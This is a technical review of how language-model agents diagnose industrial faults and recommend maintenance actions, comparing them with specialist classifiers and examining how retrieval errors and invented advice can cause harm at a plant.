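The language models alone were right 64.67% of the time on average. Giving them the specialist's answer raised this to 77.43%, a gain of 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9). But the specialist alone scored 83.33%, so adding a language model lowered accuracy by 5.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). Always picking whichever of the two was right would have given 92.76%, so a better way of combining them could have beaten the specialist alone.

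### Missed corrections and harmful acceptances

Seven models and 150 runs give 1,050 answers. In 394 of them, either the specialist or the unaided model was right, but not both.

In 295 cases, the specialist was right and the model alone was wrong. The final answer was still wrong in 140 of them, and these are called missed corrections. In one run, the ratio between two feed components was disturbed, but Qwen 3.8 diagnosed a loss of feed. The specialist named the right fault, but Qwen kept its own diagnosis.

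A harmful acceptance occurs when the model alone is right, the specialist is wrong, and the final answer is wrong. This happened in 15 of 99 opportunities. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly called one run normal, then changed its answer to a sticking cooling-water valve because the specialist had suggested it.

Compared with copying the specialist, the models lost 140 answers through missed corrections and nine where both sources were right. They gained 84 by keeping their own correct answers and three where both sources were wrong. The net loss of 62 answers out of 1,050 is the 5.9-point gap.

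The averages hide very different habits. The table combines the published accuracies with counts worked out from each model's published rates.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the specialist's answer | Correct advice adopted when the model was wrong | Own correct answers kept when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
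| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist. The specialist was right on 15 of the 25 runs that Opus got wrong, but Opus didn't adopt its answer on any of them. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model to beat the specialist, by one run, and it did so mostly by copying the specialist's answers.

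The specialist falsely reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs. The models alone did so in 8 of 175 answers, and the models with advice in 17 of 175. A plant struggling with false alarms might prefer the models with advice to the specialist, even though they are less accurate overall.

These false alarms also explain most of the 92.76%. Of the 99 answers that only the language model got right, 94 were for normal runs. The two sources complemented each other mainly because this specialist was bad at recognizing a healthy plant. A simple rule might exploit that, depending on how often the language models mistake real faults for normal operation.

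### Better prompts and more reasoning

As a remedy, Kim told the model that it had two fallible sources, that it should decide which one the evidence supported better, and that it should not automatically defer to either. In another version, Kim also reminded the model of its own earlier diagnosis. In a further test, Kim kept the original prompt but replaced the specialist with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

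| Setup | Specialist alone | Model with advice | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to arbitrate | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Instruction and earlier diagnosis | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Original prompt, random forest | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

The instructions made the models less willing to change their answers without making them better at judging when to do so. With the reminder, the models kept every correct answer but also rejected nearly three-quarters of the corrections. Tracking only harmful acceptances would have missed those rejections and made the prompt look completely successful.

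The main runs used a low reasoning setting and asked only for a label, which limited how much the models could reason. Kim repeated the test on four of them at a high setting. Their accuracy without advice rose by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with advice rose by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. They still missed about half the corrections. This is weak evidence against longer reasoning, though, because Claude Opus 5.5 typically used no reasoning tokens even at the high setting. A model that writes out its comparison of the two diagnoses might do better.

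Kim's choice of specialist probably also left more room for improvement than a typical specialist would. To have enough disagreements to study, Kim required a specialist with at least 15 errors on 150 development runs, and at least one language model had to match or beat it. Two candidates qualified, and Kim chose the logistic regression because it left more cases that only a language model got right. The deficit doesn't depend on that choice alone, since the random forest also beat the language models that were given its output.

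Results from the bearing data were less clear. Of 22 comparisons with enough specialist errors to analyze, the combined answer was reliably worse than the better source in three, reliably better in one, and not reliably different in the other 18. Across these datasets, a language model did not consistently improve on the better of its two sources.

### Physical evidence for bearings

Kim also used the bearing data to test whether better evidence helps a model resist bad advice. For 72 cases from Case Western Reserve University, the models received one of two summaries. The generic one listed broad features, such as the share of vibration energy in each frequency band. The physics-based one added the frequencies at which damage to each bearing part should appear and the strength of the signal there. In one case, outer-ring damage should have appeared at 107.3 Hz, and the recording had a peak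 at 108.4 Hz that was 23.5 times as strong as the background.

The prompt then attributed a wrong diagnosis to an engineer who had inspected the equipment. Kim measured its effect as

harmful switching = P(wrong after advice | right at first) − P(wrong on repeat | right at first)

The second term removes changes that would have happened without advice. Among cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from both summaries, harmful switching averaged 34.1% with the generic summary and 9.5% with the physics-based one. The rate was lower with the physics-based summary for six of the seven models and the same for GLM-5.3. The samples were small, at 14 to 36 cases per model, but the average difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

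The benefit seems to come from the extra information, because regrouping the Tennessee Eastman measurements by subsystem brought no such benefit. This suggests that a retrieval system could calculate fault frequencies for the machine being diagnosed and present them alongside the retrieved cases.

On another set of bearings, which were run until they failed, physics-based summaries cut the share of faults the models missed from 48.3% to 0.6%, but raised the share of healthy recordings they called faulty from 26.1% to 87.5%. Overall accuracy barely changed. A model that has just read what a damaged bearing looks like may be too quick to diagnose damage, and a retrieved case about a damaged bearing could have the same effect.

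### From a class label to a retrieved case

A neighbor vote produces a class label, so Kim's comparison with the better single source carries over to the battery agent almost unchanged.

Retrieved cases need their own test because they contain more information than the advice in the Tennessee Eastman runs. That advice was only a label, with no reasons or track record, and the prompt described it as "not itself physical evidence", which may have encouraged the models to discount it. A past case comes with its readings, its date and the repair that followed, so a model can reject a match with good reason if, for example, the old machine ran at a different speed. But this detail could also make a wrong case more persuasive than a wrong label.

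*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes a synthetic test in which text summaries, numbers and tool outputs contradicted each other. The language models followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable. A diagnostic agent that did the same might prefer a guess recorded last week to an older diagnosis that a repair had confirmed.

Retrieved cases also aren't independent of one another or of the model. If the search and the model both rely on the same noisy recording, the noise can cause errors in both. Five matching cases may all come from one mistaken note, in which case their agreement is weak evidence, though it will look convincing in a prompt.

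A suitable experiment would pair one operating state first with a case that has the right cause, then with an equally similar case that has the wrong one. It would also include repeated calls without a case and count missed corrections and harmful acceptances separately. The Tennessee Eastman results give no reason to assume that one kind of error will dominate again.

### Leaving the language model to explain

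In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) uses conventional detectors, not a language model, to determine whether an odd reading comes from a change in the process, a faulty instrument or data corrupted on the way to the operator. The detectors can also leave the cause undetermined. A language model running on a local computer then writes two or three sentences about the decision.

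Software then checks that the text names the cause the detectors chose, uses only numbers found in the evidence (allowing for rounding), and recommends a check that suits the cause. Other rules cover format, length and any claim of a different cause. If the text fails, the operator gets a fixed template instead.

Four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters wrote 1,300 explanations of 260 simulated incidents, and 1,296 passed the rule checks. Klymenko read 50 of those and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. The rules can't detect a real number used wrongly. For example, two explanations said a sensor had been stuck for 40 seconds, which was how long the detectors had taken to decide.

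The more serious weakness is that a wrong decision gets as good an explanation as a correct one. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every explanation that passed supported the detectors' decision. Letting these language models decide would have been worse. Given the same evidence without the detectors' verdict, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. The model that corrected the most detector errors fixed nine of the 26 but disagreed with 89 of the 234 correct decisions. Larger current models would probably do better, so the comparison supports leaving the decision to the detectors mainly in plants that have to run a small model on site.

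*A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) divides the work in the same way for rotating machinery. A neural network identifies the fault and outputs its confidence and a measure of how well the vibration matches the expected frequency. The language model turns these outputs into a report.

### Adding causal chains to a classifier's answer

*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a light-aircraft system that combines a classifier with a language model. The classifier examines simulated engine data from a Cessna 172P and assigns probabilities to 19 faults and normal operation. The software then gives DeepSeek's chat model the leading candidates, the sensors that deviate most, and the matching entries from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) knowledge base. An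 entry for an oil cooler fault would describe how the oil gets hotter, becomes thinner and loses pressure. The chat model writes a report that compares the chain of effects in the entry with the readings and discusses why the other candidates are less likely.

The classifier reached an F1 of 0.961, averaged over the 20 classes, when the researchers compared each faulty flight with a simulated healthy twin that had the same starting conditions and sensor noise. Real aircraft have no such twin, but a version that predicts the healthy readings instead of taking them from a twin scored 0.955, also on simulated flights.

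They scored the reports automatically and compared them with a template that involved no language model.

| Report | Share of causal chain covered | Agreement with sensor evidence | Agreement with classifier | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with FMEA entries | 0.706 | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.122 |
| Language model without FMEA entries | 0.343 | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.152 |
| Fixed template | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.054 |

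Retrieving the FMEA entries doubled the coverage of the causal chain, but the template scored higher than the language model on every measure. This is partly due to the scoring, since a template that copies the whole chain will cover nearly all of it. Wei and colleagues argue from individual cases that the language model adds things the scores don't measure, such as connections between subsystems and explanations of why an expected anomaly is absent. That may be true, but a test of whether mechanics make better decisions with these reports would be more convincing.

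The scores also don't show whether the FMEA entries help catch a wrong classification, because a report that repeats the classifier's mistake gets full marks for agreeing with the classifier. The entries came from the same fault models that generated the simulated data, so they fit the test faults better than a real FMEA table would fit a real engine.

### Tracing faults through a system graph

Ordinary code can calculate the answers to some diagnostic questions. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) applies this approach to a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system, which sends water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails. A language model, GPT-4o, turns a description of the feedwater system into a graph that links the plant's goals to functions, components and the conditions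 each component must meet. When an operator asks a question, the model chooses a tool, the tool works out the answer, and the model puts the result into words.

One tool works upward from the components. For each condition j that a component has to meet, it calculates

P(condition j met | data) = Σ_i P(condition j met | state i) · P(state i | data)

where the states might be working, degraded and failed. It then combines the components. If a function needs all of them (an AND gate), the tool multiplies their probabilities of success. If any one is enough (an OR gate), the probability is 1 − Π(1 − P).

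The plant has three water storage tanks and needs all of them. If, using invented figures, each tank is working with probability 0.90, degraded with probability 0.08 and failed with probability 0.02, and can supply enough water in those states with probability 0.99, 0.60 and 0, then each tank supplies enough water with probability 0.939. All three do so with probability 0.939³, or about 0.83. If one tank is known to have failed, the probability that the function succeeds drops to zero, and the tool traces the effect up to the plant's safety goal. Another tool works downward and lists the combinations of components that would keep a function going.

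This prevents the language model from inventing a causal path during a diagnosis, but the model can still make mistakes when it builds the graph. If it recorded the tanks' gate as OR, the function's calculated probability of success would be 0.996 despite the same failed tank, which would wrongly reassure the operator. In five attempts at building the graph, GPT-4o got an average of 30.8 of the 33 gates right. Marandi and colleagues therefore want experts to review the graph.

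The agent was also tested on 60 questions, five times each. It chose the right tool or query, with the right inputs, 96% to 98% of the time. These results measure how well it understood the questions, not whether it could diagnose a real fault. The tools need the probability of each component state, which has to come from sensors, classifiers, maintenance records or expert judgment. Conflicting evidence is therefore still a problem when setting these inputs. If a sensor and a work order disagree about a tank, the graph can be used to calculate the consequences of either, but not to determine which is right.

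In a follow-up, *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) modeled a larger system, the emergency coolant injection of a closed reactor at Millstone in Connecticut. Their software retrieved ten passages of documentation for each step in building the graph. It found every goal and function in all five attempts but usually missed a few components. Of the gates joining components to their functions, 89% to 96% were right. A missing component is dangerous because the tool will leave it out of every answer without warning. The researchers checked the structure against an expert's graph but didn't test whether both graphs give the same diagnoses.

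Both systems also assume that components fail independently. If poor maintenance has damaged two redundant pumps, multiplying their failure probabilities makes the pair look far safer than it is. The newer system adds a written warning about shared causes when it lists ways to keep a function going, but it doesn't change the calculation.

### A separate rule for choosing sources

In the Tennessee Eastman runs where only one source was right, always following the specialist would have been correct 75% of the time (295 of 394), compared with 61% for the language models. A fixed rule can therefore beat a model's judgment, but only where the rule suits the sources.

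Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed rule works everywhere. In a simple version of the argument, retrieved material is right in a share π of disagreements and the model's own answer is right in the rest. Always following the retrieved material succeeds with probability π, and always following the model with probability 1 − π. The better choice succeeds with the larger of the two, so each rule loses on one side of π = 0.5. The size of the disagreement doesn't help either, because it doesn't indicate which source is wrong. A good decision needs separate evidence about each source and an estimate of how often each is right:

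odds that the specialist is right = earlier odds × strength of the evidence in this case

For the Tennessee Eastman disagreements, the prior odds were about three to one in the specialist's favor, so a rule should overrule the specialist only if the evidence in a particular case favors the model by more than three to one. For retrieved cases, a plant could estimate the odds from how often matches of a given similarity had led to the right diagnosis, but only if somebody recorded what each repair found.

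*TrustMargin* (2026) describes a rule for question answering that needs no training. The same model answers once with the retrieved passages and once without them. The answer based on retrieval is used only if the model didn't strongly prefer its original answer, and if the support comes from the passages together with the question rather than from the passages alone. Checking the source of support would be useful in a plant, where a vivid report of a cracked bearing might suggest that diagnosis whatever the question. But checking the model's preference could block corrections when the model is confident and wrong, which is when they matter most.

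Retrieved cases can also be used to test the diagnostic tools. In *Agentic4PDM* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), software finds the most similar labeled recording for each possible fault. A language model identifies which properties of the signal remain unclear and picks tools to measure them. Before a tool's result counts as checked evidence, the software runs the same tool on the retrieved recordings, whose faults are known. If the tool gets even one wrong, its result becomes advisory, meaning it can suggest ideas but shouldn't overturn other evidence. The language model still weighs the results and proposes the fault.

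This agent improved on the trained classifiers it consulted. On two public datasets, it corrected one classifier's errors in 19.9% of cases and introduced new errors in 10.2%, a net gain of 9.7 percentage points. A language model can therefore improve on a trained classifier's accuracy, at least when the model has measuring tools and the classifier is weak. The classifiers here had only 50 training examples per class. Each diagnosis by the agent cost about ten cents.

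On one bearing dataset with three classes, the full system was right 47.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 42.6% without the reference checks on the tools, and to 37.2%, not far above guessing, when ordinary top-K retrieval replaced the search for one recording per fault. The most similar recordings may all show the same fault, leaving the model without examples of the other possible faults. Even the full system was wrong more often than right, but retrieving the best match for each plausible fault is a simple change that other agents could try.

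## Moving from a diagnosis to a recommended action

Suppose an agent correctly diagnoses a pitted outer ring in one of the paper machine's bearings. The plant can stop the machine today to replace the bearing or run it until the next planned stop in ten days. To use invented figures, stopping today costs $40,000 in lost production, and a seized bearing would cost $300,000. If the bearing has a 5% chance of seizing within ten days, waiting has an expected cost of $15,000, so it makes sense to wait. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost rises to $60,000 and the plant should stop today, even though the diagnosis is the same.

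The severity of the damage affects that chance, but other facts can override the calculation. The plant may have no spare bearing. Before anyone opens the machine, somebody has to isolate it by locking off the power and closing any valves that feed it, which may mean stopping other equipment too. A risk of injury or an operating limit, such as a maximum vibration level, can require a stop regardless of cost.

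Manuals contain only some of the facts needed to recommend an action. Ha and Islam point out that aircraft technicians gather their tools before starting a job, but the maintenance manual covers only the procedures, and the parts catalog only illustrates and describes the components. The stock of spares and the date of the next planned shutdown are in the plant's own systems. An agent without access to those systems can name the fault but can't sensibly choose between stopping today and waiting.

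### Inspect, repair, keep running or change a setting

The evidence an agent needs depends on what it recommends. To recommend an inspection, it needs a short list of plausible faults and a check whose result would differ depending on which fault is present. The check also has to be safe to do with the machine in its current state. While the machine is running, a technician can measure the temperature of a bearing housing from a distance, but can't safely remove a guard.

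Repairing a part costs more than inspecting it and can introduce new faults, so someone should first confirm that the part is faulty. The agent also needs the approved procedure for that equipment model, the spare part, the isolation steps, and a reason to expect the repair to reduce the risk.

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how a repair would change the risk of failure. A statistical model calculates the risk from recent sensor data and maintenance history. The software then changes the inputs as a repair would, for example by resetting the hours since the last service, and calculates the risk again. With these estimates, two language models predicted the direction of the change correctly in 88% and 91% of cases, compared with about 45% without them. However, the reference answers also came from a risk model, so this mainly shows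 that the language models could use its output. The expert ratings are more informative, and they show that severe overclaims fell from 28% of answers with a language model alone to 2% with the full system, which also requires each answer to cite its records and sends doubtful answers to a person.

An agent can easily recommend that a machine keep running because it found nothing wrong. That advice needs its own evidence, including current readings within limits, an estimate of how fast a fault could develop, and a date for the next check. The battery agent's advice to continue routine monitoring, which its experts scored at 90, relied on a prediction that there would be no alarms.

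A change to a control setting takes effect at once and may disturb connected equipment. The agent needs information on what the setting affects, who may change it, and how to reverse the change.

### From a monitoring alert to an action

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, tested how well language models choose an action after a monitoring rule raises an alert. They used 118 rules that a team of ten experts had developed over seven years of use. The rules cover 16 types of equipment, mostly for heating and cooling buildings. Each rule combines conditions on sensor readings, often with a minimum duration, and lists possible causes or actions for a technician to check.

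Software turned the rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions. If a rule required (A or B) and C, the software split it into "A and C" and "B and C" and wrote questions for each. In most questions, the right option comes from the rule's own list and the wrong ones from the lists of dissimilar rules. The rest ask which option does not belong.

One question describes a running pump whose variable-speed drive has a steady output above 35%. For two hours, the pressure difference across the pump has been more than 4 psi away from its target. The official answer is that the pressure sensors need calibration, repair or replacement. The other options are an overwritten lighting schedule, wrongly sized equipment, and a unit that blows off too much air.

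De Silva and colleagues tested 29 language models, along with programs that pick the option whose embedding is closest to the question's embedding. The scores below weight each type of equipment equally.

| Model | Standard questions | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.6% | 56.6% |
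| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 69.9% | 55.6% |
| o1 | 65.4% | 24.8% |
| Best embedding program | 52.7% | 38.9% |

The top three are effectively tied. Answers to questions from the same rule tend to be right or wrong together, so the main set of questions has the statistical weight of only about 130 independent ones. In the version with ten options, the embedding program beat more than half of the language models, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 35% on pumps.

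Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of 40 questions. None found the official answer to 12 of them, but leading language models gave the official answer to 10 of those 12. The models may contain more information about unfamiliar equipment than any one practitioner has, but some official answers may also reflect the rule writers' reasoning more than what a technician would do.

Other versions altered the questions in ways that should reveal whether a model had understood them:

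- Rewriting the symbolic conditions as ordinary prose lowered scores by 4.2 points on average across 17 models.
- After changes to the order, labels and wording of the ten-option questions, no model got more than 51.5% right in both the original and altered forms.
- Removing the description of the equipment cost the three models tested between 8.6 and 10.2 points.

The most worrying result came when De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in their questions, changing "above" to "below", and added "none of the above" as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the original answer 63% of the time and the new correct one only 21%. None of the eight models chose the correct answer more than 24% of the time. An agent that behaved this way could recommend a repair when the reading is normal. The researchers checked the reversed questions by hand, but some of the original answers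 may still be defensible, because a sensor that needs calibration can read too low as well as too high.

A rule may list several possible causes, such as a blocked valve and a slipping belt, and a technician has to decide which to check first. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can make this decision, because the questions test whether an action belongs to an alert and do not require ranking the relevant actions. Every question within an equipment type also has the same weight, although some mistakes cost more. When De Silva and colleagues added up the experts' estimated savings for correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, ahead of the more accurate Claude Opus 4.6, because it did better on the rules with larger estimated savings.

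### Past cases favor common faults

In an earlier study, *Large Language Model Agents as Prognostics and Health Management Copilots* (2024), Lukens, McCabe and colleagues tested whether past cases improve troubleshooting advice. They used 394 cases that GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment, had published to market its monitoring service, putting 100 in a searchable store and using the other 294 as tests. For each alert, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote ten troubleshooting steps, either without past cases or with up to ten similar ones for the same type of machine. A second call to GPT-3.5, which included the true fault, judged whether each step would find it.

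| | Without past cases | With past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 375 of 399 (94.0%) | 383 of 399 (96.0%) |
| Average number of steps to find the fault | 3.49 | 2.49 |

In one case, misalignment had raised the temperature of a gas turbine's bearing from 215°F to 245°F. The plan written without past cases didn't get to the bearing until step 5, while the plan written with them included an alignment check at step 2. Lukens and colleagues conclude that past cases made the system more likely to recommend checks based on frequently observed events.

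The improvement is uncertain because the judge overestimated how many faults the steps would find. On a sample of 24 faults, it estimated that the steps would find 95.8%, while a human expert put the figure at 70.8%. The two agreed only a quarter of the time on which step would find the fault. The judge also didn't account for how invasive each step was, although the prompt specified the least invasive steps first. Checking a turbine's alignment usually means shutting it down, so doing that check sooner isn't always better than starting with the oil supply and maintenance records.

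Favoring common faults is often sensible. If most hot bearings at a plant turn out to be misaligned, checking alignment early will usually save time. But a fault's frequency doesn't measure the cost of missing it. A fault that has a 60% chance of being present and would cost $5,000 if missed has an expected cost of $3,000. One with a 2% chance that would cost $500,000 has an expected cost of $10,000, so it may deserve the earlier check. The rarer fault is also more likely to be missing from ten retrieved cases.

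The GE Vernova collection makes this problem worse. It contains only successful detections, and ten of its 36 types of machine account for 82% of the cases. A store of 100 randomly chosen cases would have, on average, fewer than one for each of the other 26 types. Lukens and colleagues warn that rare but serious faults may be underrepresented and suggest searching manuals as well. An agent could also take the most severe failures from the machine's FMEA table and add a check for each, even if no past case mentions it.

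### Trying an action before carrying it out

A diagnostic agent that can change control settings needs a way to predict what its changes will do. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built one for a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has five pairs of pumps, each with one running and one on standby, and 11 automatic safety interlocks that the agent can't override.

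Monitoring software first confirms that the plant is operating abnormally. A diagnostic step then ranks possible faults. When a language model does the ranking, it may name only faults from a fixed catalog, and it must give evidence for and against each fault and suggest checks that would distinguish them. The software uses the three highest-ranked faults to search a graph of the plant's equipment, limits and permitted actions. A planning step uses the results to draft a brief with the goal and the available options.

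In another call, a language model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a standby pump or reducing the feed. Software rejects any command that isn't on the permitted list or is outside its allowed range. The plan then goes through one of five forms of validation. If the plan fails, the model gets the reasons and can try again, up to four proposals in all.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested 20 scenarios with one to three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop with each form of validation.

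| Model | None | Second call to the model as judge | Simulated copy | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulated copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

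In the first row, a language model made the diagnosis, and the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, a fixed program made the diagnosis, and the agent usually acted once per fault. Each scenario ran only once per setup, so differences of one or two stops mean little.

For most models, much of the improvement came before any validation. Eight scenarios involved a failed pump without a leak or loss of cooling, and the main remedy was to start the standby pump. A simple automatic rule might have prevented up to eight of the 18 stops without a language model. The reported savings, up to $265,000 out of a $399,000 loss, mostly reflect the number of stops because each stop carried an assumed charge of $20,000.

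Validation produced its largest gain with Llama and the fixed rules, where stops fell from 13 to seven. In the other setups, validation helped most when the agent could keep intervening. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the column was leaking. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. With the simulated copy, the agent instead reduced the feed and the demand for liquid from the drum, and the plant kept running until the leak ended.

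The copy began from the simulator's exact state, including the active faults, and followed the same equations for the next 30 minutes, an advantage it could not have with a real plant. It could therefore test a proposal against the true fault even when the diagnosis was wrong. The fixed program ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. In a real plant, a person or program would have to specify which fault the copy should simulate, so a wrong diagnosis could produce both a bad proposal and a simulation in which that proposal appears to work.

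The simulated plant also paused while the agent decided. With the copy, Mistral took an average of 405 seconds per decision. After one pump failure, the plant would have stopped in about 414 seconds, and detecting that type of failure took roughly two minutes in a separate test. If the plant had kept running during the decision, one that took the average time would have come too late.

The fixed rules check that the agent has cited trusted readings, identified the hazard, followed the required steps and stayed within its authority. The language model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence, and the rules don't predict what the plant will do. Without validation, Llama did nothing in the four scenarios where the only fault was a single pump failure, but with the rules it started the standby pump. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that having to fill in a structured record may have guided the model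 toward a usable command.

In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns the column's vapor back into liquid, lost most of its cooling, and none of the single actions evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The right response in those scenarios is to call for help or begin a controlled shutdown, so an agent also needs to be able to recommend these steps.

### Copying approved steps word for word

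Once the agent has chosen a repair, it should avoid rewriting the procedure. *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to make a language model copy from an aircraft maintenance manual. The model returns only a passage identifier and the positions of the first and last words to extract. Ordinary code then copies that span.

When told exactly which text to extract, Llama 3.3 copied it perfectly 3% of the time, and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so 6% of the time. When each word in the passage was numbered, these figures rose to 59% and 76%. The better model still got the boundaries wrong in about a quarter of the extractions.

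The next test used 100 questions about a light aircraft. A separate program scored each answer from 0 to 1 for consistency with the retrieved text. Extraction raised this score from 0.836 to 0.939 for Llama and from 0.794 to 0.931 for the DeepSeek version. It lowered the overlap between Llama's answers and the reference answers from 0.477 to 0.377, but raised the DeepSeek version's overlap from 0.313 to 0.365. Extraction therefore reduced invented text but sometimes made the answers less useful.

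Text copied exactly from a passage can still be unsafe. If the copy starts a few words late, it may leave out a warning or a condition. One reference answer, on how to clean a fuel strainer, is "with compressed air", which is accurate but incomplete. The method also could not report that the passages lacked an answer, so when the search failed, it could copy the wrong procedure word for word.

A safer design would number whole steps instead of words. The model would choose a step, and the software would copy it in full, with any warnings that apply and the manual's revision. In airline maintenance, where technicians must read the certified manual itself, the agent should only direct them to the right task, as Jo's system does.

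### A recommendation for a pump

The DiagnosticIQ pump question shows why a recommendation should keep readings separate from conclusions. In one explanation of the official answer, a model reasoned that the drive's steady output meant a normal load, so the pressure sensor was probably wrong. An expert scored this explanation 2 out of 10. A variable-speed drive should normally respond when the pressure is off target. If it doesn't, it may be in manual mode, in which case the pressure really is off target.

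Suppose a chilled-water pump has one sensor for control and another for monitoring. A safe recommendation might look like this, with invented readings and documents:

| Part | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Observed facts | At 14:00, the monitoring sensor showed a pressure difference of 13 psi; the target is 20 psi. The drive's output has stayed at 62% for 24 hours. Vibration and motor temperature are within limits. |
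| Inferred fault | Either the monitoring sensor reads low or the drive is in manual mode. Neither is confirmed. |
| Source and revision | Pump manual, revision D, sections 4.2 and 6.1; one past case in which a new sensor fixed the problem. |
| Discriminating check | Read the calibrated gauge across the pump and the mode on the drive's panel. Do not open the pump. |
| Action | If the gauge shows 20 psi, keep the pump running and schedule a sensor calibration using section 6.1. If it shows 13 psi and the drive is in manual, find out why before asking the operator to restore automatic control. |
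| Stop conditions | Stop the work and call the supervisor if there is a leak, or if vibration or motor temperature passes the limit in section 4.2. |
| Option to abstain | If the gauge shows 13 psi and the drive is in automatic, make no repair recommendation and send the case to an engineer. |

The past case makes a faulty sensor plausible, but replacing the sensor first would not fix a pump stuck in manual mode. The check takes a few minutes, doesn't interrupt the cooling, and distinguishes between the two explanations. One result supports advising the technician to keep the system running and calibrate the sensor later, while another supports advising a change to the controls, subject to the plant's approval rules.

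The exact readings also matter. If the drive had been steady at 100% instead of 62%, the controller might have set it to maximum to raise the pressure. A worn pump or an open bypass valve would then be possible causes, and the agent would need a different check. The original alert requires only a steady output above 35%, so a technician who received it without the actual reading could not tell these two cases apart.

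## How retrieval errors and invented advice can cause harm

Suppose a chilled-water pump is stuck in manual mode, but an agent blames its pressure sensor. The technician replaces a working sensor, which costs money, exposes someone to the hazards of the job and can introduce a new fault. Everyone may then assume the problem is solved while the pump keeps delivering too little pressure.

Plants are likely to undercount cases of false reassurance because these may leave no evidence until the machine fails, whereas an unnecessary intervention usually leaves some, such as a removed part that turns out to be undamaged.

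### From a bad match to a damaged machine

An agent could retrieve the wrong one of the two Fincantieri manual entries for missing vibration readings. If the signal cable has failed and the agent retrieves the entry for a faulty sensor, the technician replaces a good sensor and the readings stay missing, which reveals the mistake. A loose cable connection is more dangerous because moving the cable during the replacement may bring the readings back for a few days, so the technician closes the order as a success. When the readings drop out again, a bearing can wear out with nothing monitoring it.

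A procedure for the wrong equipment variant is easiest to spot before work starts, by comparing the machine's nameplate with the procedure's heading. Afterwards, the mistake may be hard to see. A torque value from a similar pump can leave the bolts so loose that the joint leaks weeks later, or so tight that they stretch. A superseded procedure may be recognizable only by its revision number. If a newer revision added a valve to the isolation list, a technician following the old revision could open a pipe that is still under pressure.

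Past cases can mislead in the same way. Suppose a stored case records that someone greased a noisy bearing, but not that the noise came back. The agent recommends grease again, and the bearing keeps deteriorating. A second work order for the same bearing soon after the first is a sign that the grease didn't fix the fault, but only helps if somebody connects the two orders. When no stored case truly matches a fault, the closest ones may all concern faulty sensors, so the agent blames a sensor and the machine keeps running with the real fault. Retrieved cases that disagree with each other, or that come from very different machines, are a warning that there may be no true match.

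A model can also retrieve the right page but report it incorrectly. The Cessna 172 manual gives a torque of 450 to 500 inch-pounds for one type of half-inch tube fitting. Ha and colleagues' system reported this correctly, but if it had written "foot-pounds", the technician would have aimed for twelve times the right torque, and comparing only the digits with the manual would not have revealed the error.

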